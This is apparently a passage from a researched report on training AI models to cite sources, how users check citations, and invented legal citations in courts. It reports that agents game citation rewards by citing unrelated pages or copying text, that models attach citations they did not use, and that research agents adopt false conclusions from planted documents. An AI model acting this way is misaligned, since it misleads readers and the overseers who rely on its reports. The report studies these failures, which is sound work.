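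The best citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could learn during training to cite more text instead of better text. When the researchers did not correct for this, F1 on HotpotQA, one of the benchmark's datasets, fell from 64.1 to 60.5, and precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9. They fixed the problem by padding the shorter citations in the original answers with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad. With the padding, F1 rose to 71.5. Training on four times as many examples undid most of that gain and made the citations almost twice as long.

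In another version, the researchers also replaced LongCite's examples with ones generated by an automatic removal test. This version eventually reached an F1 of 71.5 across the whole benchmark, but answer correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6 in the first stage of training. They suspect the examples lacked ordinary instruction-following tasks, so the drop probably came from the choice of training data rather than from learning to cite.

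Faithfulness means that the model used the source it cites. The removal test comes closer to measuring this than a judge who only compares the sentence with the page. If the model would write the sentence with a probability of 0.90 without the passage and 0.92 with only the passage, the reward is 0.02. But Chuang and colleagues use the reward to choose between citations for a sentence that already exists, so the sentence can still keep the best of several citations that the model did not need. LongBench-Cite measures support, so the improvement in F1 does not show that faithfulness also improved.

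The test can also miss a source that mattered. If a newspaper has copied the river level from the water authority, removing either page leaves the figure available on the other, so the chatbot would still write the sentence and neither page would appear necessary. This must be common in news, where many sites publish the same agency report.

### Finding a source after writing the answer

If a model is rewarded only for whether the source it cites agrees with its sentence, it can earn the reward without having used the source to write the sentence. For example, a chatbot could write from what it learned in training that a river was at its highest since 1998, search until it found a page that agreed, and earn the full reward.

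In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model that can already name Germany's capital without a source can cite either a document stating that Berlin is the capital or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. Rewarding the model for citing documents that support its answer teaches it to avoid the nightlife document, which helps readers, but does not teach it to base its answer on the document it cites.

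Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model can be led to move its citation to an irrelevant passage. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and a question, copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still among the passages.

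This happened for 9 to 15 per cent of cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3 per cent on a set of web pages. The researchers then tested three search agents built from the same model, which other teams had trained with reinforcement learning mainly to reach correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, as two were statistically indistinguishable from it and one was 3 points worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points, so it rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

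Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the cartoon passage did contain the copied words after the change. The test is better evidence that the model matches words when it chooses a citation than that it ignored the article when it wrote its first answer. All the models also worked from five fixed passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches.

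The agents also differed in how often they refused to answer. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 per cent of the questions in one set, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. Another agent refused less often than the original model on every set. Search-R1 may have refused because it could not run another search, so its higher refusal rate does not establish that training for correct answers generally makes models more cautious.

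Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. They did not try it, but other researchers have trained models on a similar removal test.

### Reporting what the answer relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to end each answer with a line naming the information they had relied on. The method, called CREDIT, has four steps:

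1. The model answers a question with some extra information, such as a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage or a search tool's result.
2. It answers the same question four times without that information.
3. If at most one of the four answers agrees with the suggested one, and the model gave the suggested answer when it had the information, the information was influential. If at least three agree, it was not. The researchers discard cases in which two agree.
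4. They correct the last line of the original answer to match this finding and fine-tune the model on the result.

They score the line by its balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model credits information that influenced it and how often it leaves out information that did not. Random guessing scores 0.50. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.49 to 0.86 on users' suggestions. Before training, the model left out every influential suggestion. Afterwards, it left out 14 per cent of them and wrongly credited 14 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its answers were about as accurate as before.

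The results depended on which part of the output the researchers trained. When they taught the model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, which users do not see, it scored 0.74 there but still only 0.50 in the final answer.

The skill transferred only partly to new kinds of information. The trained model's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on passages from another benchmark that argued for wrong answers. But it barely improved on notes in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a model. Training on users' suggestions alone reduced the model's score on search tools' results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nothing. Anyone who trained a chatbot this way would need examples of every kind of source it might be given.

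Large commercial models without this training do poorly. Eleven of them scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine credited an influential suggestion at most 31 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55 per cent of the time but also credited 23 per cent of suggestions that had not mattered. These results concern suggestions and short answers, so they do not show how often AI search cites sources unfaithfully, but they cast doubt on whether such models can reliably report what they used.

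*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) identifies a group of components inside a model that together produce citations, and describes interventions that restored missing citations and improved citation accuracy on questions with several documents. Examining these components might eventually test faithfulness more directly than removing passages and watching the output.

### Citation rewards for search agents

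Rewarding a search agent only for correct answers can make it careless about finding sources to cite. Suppose a user asks who designed the town hall in the town where a certain river set its flood record in 1998. The agent might guess a famous architect without ever identifying the town. If the guess is right, the agent gets the same reward as it would for careful research.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used a language model to break such questions into single facts. An agent got credit for a fact only if its final response named the people, places or things involved, the pages it cited supported the fact, and a chain of supported facts connected it to the answer. The total reward was:

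R = 0.7A + 0.3AS

A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. S is the agent's share of credited facts, divided by the highest share among its attempts at the same question. A correct answer with half as many credited facts as the best attempt scores 0.85, and a wrong answer scores 0 however well the agent cites.

The researchers compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that all three had solved from BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. These questions contained 10.1 facts on average.

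| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported by those pages | Supported facts connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Examples, then rewards for correct answers and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the agent cite fewer pages and support fewer facts than before. Adding the citation reward reversed this and made the agent more accurate. On the full BrowseComp benchmark, with plenty of room for long searches, the version trained with the citation reward answered 24.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 18.9 per cent for the version rewarded only for answers.

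When the researchers raised the weight of the citation reward from 0.3 to 0.5 in a smaller agent, its accuracy on the GAIA test fell from 50 to 42 per cent. The agent did even worse when they also rewarded well-cited wrong answers.

Agents also tried to game this reward. Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited pages per answer so that an agent could not succeed by citing everything. Without the rule about connected facts, agents learned to find things that matched individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. Because the judge pools the text of all the cited pages, an agent can still earn full credit when it attaches the right page to the wrong sentence, which would mislead a reader who clicks the link.

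The agent also wrote better reports on DeepResearch Bench, scoring 42.0 compared with 39.3. The researchers reported its scores for thoroughness, insight, readability and following instructions, but not for citation accuracy. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a report can do well on such measures even if readers cannot verify its individual citations.

### Long reports and what agents leave out

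A model rewarded for supporting its claims can find sources after writing them, or it can write only what is easy to cite. Suppose a flood summary has five sentences and sources support three of them. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, cutting the other two raises it from 60 to 100 per cent. Cutting the clause about 1998 would improve the summary, but it would be a serious loss to cut a correct warning about tap water because the chatbot failed to find a page for it.

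In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write long reports using a reward that discourages such omissions. For each question, another model searches the web and lists what a good report should contain. It then keeps updating the list by comparing the agent's latest attempts, and can add penalties for unwanted behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision.

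On a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, this stage of training raised citation precision by 25 points and recall by 20. The reports also covered 11 points more of the required content, so the agent did not improve its citations by saying less. The agent also transferred fairly well to a new subject. On 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, for which it had no special training, the share of its cited claims that the sources fully supported was competitive with that of much larger commercial systems. Some of those systems gave more correct final answers.

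It is less clear that the specific reward for citations caused the improvement. The researchers turned it off after 650 training steps because it seemed to have had its effect and was slowing training. They turned it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had got worse. Yet when they ran part of the training both with and without the reward, overall performance was comparable. They attribute the gains to the evolving list of requirements. An agent's citations may need monitoring throughout training, even after they appear to have stopped improving.

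The wording of a reward can encourage copying. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the instructions for the AI judge describe a fully supported statement as one that is "almost identical" to the source. An agent that copies a sentence from the water authority would score higher than one that explains it in simpler words. The citation reward weights support at 0.6 and correct structure at 0.4, so perfectly structured citations with no support would earn 0.4.

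Restricting what an agent may cite is a more dependable way to stop it from inventing sources. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that reads a passage from a scientific paper and tries to identify the paper its author cited. The agent may name only a paper it has retrieved that also has a record in the Semantic Scholar database, so it cannot cite one that does not exist. During training, it gets a reward only if its choice matches the author's. This signal is convenient, but another paper might support the passage just as well, and authors sometimes cite the wrong one.

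Training a model to cite its sources does not make those sources reliable. For *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for false conclusions, varied how authoritative they looked, and gave them to research agents. The tested agents, which included Gemini Deep Research, could adopt the false conclusions in their reports. Defences applied before and after the agents did their research reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They recommend checking evidence as it enters the agent's notes instead of only at the end. Without such checks, an agent trained to support every sentence might become better at defending a false conclusion.

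### Naming the documents behind what a model learned

All the methods so far depend on text supplied to the model. When a chatbot answers from its training, usually nothing links its words to the documents it learned them from. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little for each document, and many documents affect the same numbers.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) proposes creating that link during training. Developers train the model on documents that each include an identifier. They then fine-tune it on questions whose answers include the right identifier, using only some of the documents because making examples for all of them would be expensive. The important test is asking the model to identify documents left out of fine-tuning, because this shows whether it has learned a general skill or only the examples.

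In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that placing identifiers next to the text was not enough to teach a model to cite its sources. Their method, Active Indexing, continues the model's training with exercises that connect documents' content to their identifiers in both directions. For the flood, one exercise might ask what the water authority's page reported on Tuesday, and another which page reported a level of 3.1 metres. This improved citation precision and recall by up to 32 points over more passive training, and more exercises gave better results. Combining this knowledge with retrieval also made the model less dependent on the quality of the search results.

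These methods mainly teach a model to name a document that supports its answer. They do not guarantee faithfulness, because a model that has read the same river level on ten pages may name one page without any evidence that it influenced the answer more than the other nine. A model could also give a plausible identifier for the wrong document, so software would still need to look up the document and compare it with the answer. Training on yesterday's pages does not help a model cite a page published today, which it would still need to retrieve.

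### Exact quotations and matching text

Some systems show a source's original words instead of relying on the model to describe them. The agent trained by Shao and colleagues, for example, attaches its claims to short passages that its search tools returned. When a system displays an exact quotation, ordinary software can also check that every character appears in the source, without an AI judge. This guarantees that the quotation exists in the source and saves the reader from searching a long page for it.

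An exact quotation does not guarantee that the source supports the claim. The water authority's page might contain "3.1 metres" in a table for the previous year, and quoting that figure beside a sentence about Tuesday would be misleading. Quotations are also less convenient for summaries. In one example from Chuang and colleagues, a summary sentence drew on three separate sentences of a government report, and a reader would need all three to check it.

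*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to its training data by searching trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches. This requires no change to the model, but it needs the complete training data, which most commercial developers keep private.

The tool looks for the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. To find matches quickly, it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. It searches the index by repeatedly halving the part that remains, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

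Small changes in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, each new name broke the match into short pieces that many programs share, and the true source no longer came first. OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. The rival's developers ran this test, but the weakness follows directly from searching for exact text.

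An exact match also does not prove that the model learned a claim from that document. If a chatbot without search wrote the flood caption, the tool might find "highest level since 1998" in articles about a dozen other rivers. An editor would learn from these that the phrase is common, but not whether it was true of this river.

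## Whether people check, and whether checking catches errors

The fifth claim in the case for disclosure is that people check what needs checking and can get errors corrected. However well a model has learned to cite, its citations help catch errors only if someone opens them.

### How often people open a source

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. Just under a fifth of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI summary. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary on 1 per cent of their visits to pages with one.

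Pew probably missed some clicks, because it repeated the searches in April to find out which summaries people had seen, recorded at most three cited sources per summary, and looked only at the next page a person visited. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would open a cited source in only 3 of every 100 visits.

People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent without one). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures and cautions that observational data can't establish cause. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users, in which Google's summaries substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results. So the summaries probably also reduce the incidental checking people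 do when they read several pages.

The best evidence on ChatGPT is *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which used records of American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website from 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. ChatGPT had not searched the web in some of its sessions, so those may have had no source to open.

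People check more when researchers have asked them to judge the answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. They counted a check whenever a participant used the mouse to inspect a citation, which apparently included hovering over it to see the web address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of nine chatbots' answers.

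The highest figure is self-reported. In 27 markets surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source. This share is low mainly because only 9 per cent use chatbots for news. The trade publication Press Gazette gives the share among people who do.

| Who | What counts as checking | Share |
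|---|---|---|
| Google users (Pew) | Clicking on a source cited in an AI summary | 1% of visits |
| ChatGPT users (Shi and colleagues) | Visiting any outside site from a session | 5.4% of sessions |
| Paid participants (Ding and colleagues) | Inspecting a citation with the mouse | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Students judging accuracy (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicking on a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine |
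| Users of chatbots for news (Press Gazette) | Saying they always or often click through | 42% of users |

The Reuters Institute acknowledges that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds best. There are few comparable figures on how many people inspect Content Credentials. The rate is unlikely to be high on platforms that remove the credential or mention AI only in a post's description.

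Oversight can still be good when people check few claims. Trusting a wrong answer about how long to boil an egg does little harm, and a reader who opened only the links behind surprising or important claims could catch most of the errors that matter. There is some evidence that people do this, since chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's survey were more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news. But selective checking works only if people can tell which claims are doubtful, and citations seem to make that harder.

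### Citations that raise trust without deserving it

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw no references, while others saw references that were valid for some answers and broken, wrong or invented for the rest. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

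References raised both trust in the answer and willingness to share it, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid references. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It also varied by topic and was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

The experiment measured trust in the answers, not whether participants could tell true ones from false. People who saw an accurate answer with a broken link were right to believe it. The quality of the references had no effect on trust, which is worrying because a reader who trusts an invented reference as much as a real one gets no protection from either. But participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw none, so the links prompted some scrutiny.

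Ding and colleagues gave participants no citations, one or five, and some participants got links taken from other people's questions. These random citations still raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links may have raised trust less than the invalid ones in Li and Aral's experiment because a link from another person's question often looks out of place, whereas an invented reference usually looks right.

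Participants who inspected the citations also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people monitor what they distrust. Some participants may instead have lost trust because of what they found.

Citations improve oversight only if the errors people catch by checking outnumber those they miss through extra trust. Suppose a reader without links would doubt 30 of 100 false statements. With links, she is more trusting and doubts only 25 per cent of the false statements she doesn't check, but she spots the error in 80 per cent of those she does. If she checks 10 of the 100, she catches 8 and doubts an average of 22.5 of the other 90, for a total of 30.5, barely more than without links. If she checks only one, the total falls to about 26, which is worse than without links. On these invented numbers, she has to check about 9 per cent of the statements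 to break even.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a person to act on a wrong output, as when an editor publishes the clause about 1998 because it has a link. It can also lead a person to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when the editor assumes that an unmarked photograph needs no inspection.

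More disclosure can lower vigilance, because a reader who sees a link or a credential may feel that somebody has already checked the content. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 and often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even for chatbots whose references were poor. Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI answers more spent less time evaluating them.

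Warnings alone don't solve this. Li and Aral also tested answers with orange highlighting on low-certainty text, and a version that added green for high certainty. Both lowered trust compared with no highlighting, but people also clicked less and spent less time on the answers.

Automation bias is also hard to overcome because checking a system that is usually right is dull. In the InkSync experiment with AI-edited emails, each check took 44 seconds on average. At that speed, an editor would need 73 minutes to check 100 citations. If 20 were faulty, she would find one about every four minutes, but if only one were faulty, she would check for over an hour to catch a single error. Few people would keep that up every day, so the remaining errors may get less scrutiny as citations improve.

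People do better when checking is quick and somebody has told them to do it, as InkSync's auditors showed. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes interviews in which researchers showed people designs that could make checking a chatbot quicker. In one design, clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the cited page. An editor with such a panel could see Tuesday's river level beside the clause about 1998 without searching the authority's website.

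It is less clear that simply telling professionals about AI involvement helps, since the experiments with developers and scientific editors gave mixed results. Such a notice also doesn't show them where the errors are. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, one participant described asking legal research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The tools might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that did not support it, which the lawyer could discover only by reading the case.

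### Invented cases in court

American courts have long had a stricter citation rule than any chatbot. Lawyers must support their arguments with past decisions and give the volume and page where each one begins. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written document that cites "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". Page 348 of volume 995 contains a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Anyone with access to the volume can find the error in a minute or two.

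This did not stop people from filing invented cases. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected similar rulings from around the world since April 2025. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough.

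Most cases involve people representing themselves. In Britain, the barrister Lee (2026) attributes 64 per cent of the 100 confirmed or suspected entries in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* to this group and 18 per cent to lawyers and law firms. Liu and colleagues point out that unrepresented people often don't know that AI can invent cases and have no subscription to the commercial databases that would reveal the inventions.

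The problem may be easing. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered".

Part of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 at the end of December 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) counted 2,203 cases in October 2026, of which 1,264 were from that year. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so he seems to have added more than 200 of them after 2025 ended. Another possibility is that filings now contain fewer invented cases and more real ones cited for points they don't support, which courts are less likely to notice.

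### Who caught them

Charlotin's table has no column for who found the false citations. Liu and colleagues explain that when filers don't verify their citations, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. Individual decisions show that opposing lawyers can be unreliable checkers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations. Opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the problem only when the court demanded an explanation, and the court refused to award them their fees. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, the court itself discovered the erroneous citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*.

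Judges also miss some errors. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a California dispute over shared custody of a dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer replied without noticing, then she cited the same cases in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. Her client appealed because the court had relied on fake cases. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but denied him relief because his own lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations.

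Lawyers can leave a citation unchecked without being careless. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that many citations support uncontroversial side points that nobody has much reason to look up. Software can check citations in bulk, but a lawyer still has to confirm that each reported error is not just a typing mistake, and the client pays for the time.

Liu and colleagues measured how much of this work AI could take over. They planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and added verified AI descriptions of real cases. The resulting test set had 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were faulty. Their best checker, an agent built on GPT-5, found 84.4 per cent of the faulty ones, but its F1 score of 55 per cent implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It found 83 per cent of the misrepresented cases but only 53 per cent of the wrong page references.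 GPT-5 is now old, and a newer model would probably do better. But faulty citations should be rarer in ordinary filings than in the test, which would make false alarms a larger share of the warnings.

Proposed rules would move the check to before filing. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. This places the duty on the person who used the AI tool, who can check most easily and has the most to lose.

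Courts offer unusually good conditions for checking. Citations have a standard form, an opponent gains by finding a mistake, and a judge can punish the person responsible. Errors still reached court orders, so readers of the flood caption, who have none of these advantages, are probably less likely to catch one. On the other hand, courts did identify hallucinated material in 2,334 cases, which would have been much harder if lawyers didn't have to cite anything. Nobody knows how many errors courts missed, so we can't use the database to work out what share they catch.

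### Readers and institutions

An ordinary reader usually has a few seconds for a picture or an answer, and if she finds a mistake she can only complain. Fact-checkers, editors, regulators and researchers can spend hours on one item and use detectors that the public can't access. An editor can withdraw a picture, and a regulator can fine a company. On this view, disclosure is mainly useful as evidence for institutions, and it doesn't matter much that few readers look at it.

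The picture of the pilot in Kuwait supports this, because AFP's fact-checkers could check more than the watermark and establish that the scene was real. An institution can also publish one correction that reaches everyone who saw the picture. By contrast, an AI label alone did not prompt ordinary readers to look for more information.

The main objection is that few institutions would have to check an enormous volume of material. Spending five minutes on each of the 140,000 agency images that DW receives in a day would take nearly 11,700 hours. Judges already complain that false citations distract them from the merits of their cases. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings. They also found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite more obscure cases, which take longer to verify.

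Institutions don't have to check everything, though. A regulator who wants to know what share of a chatbot's citations support its claims, to within 3 percentage points, needs a random sample of at most about 1,070 citations. At 44 seconds each, one person could check them in 13 hours. Fact-checkers can also use marks to help decide which pictures to examine first, and can concentrate on the pictures that spread furthest.

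Sampling can show that a chatbot often invents comparisons with past floods, and the company can then fix the fault, but this doesn't correct the answers people have already received. A fact-checker will probably notice a picture that millions of people share, but a chatbot's answer may have only one reader, and no one else will open the link if that reader doesn't.
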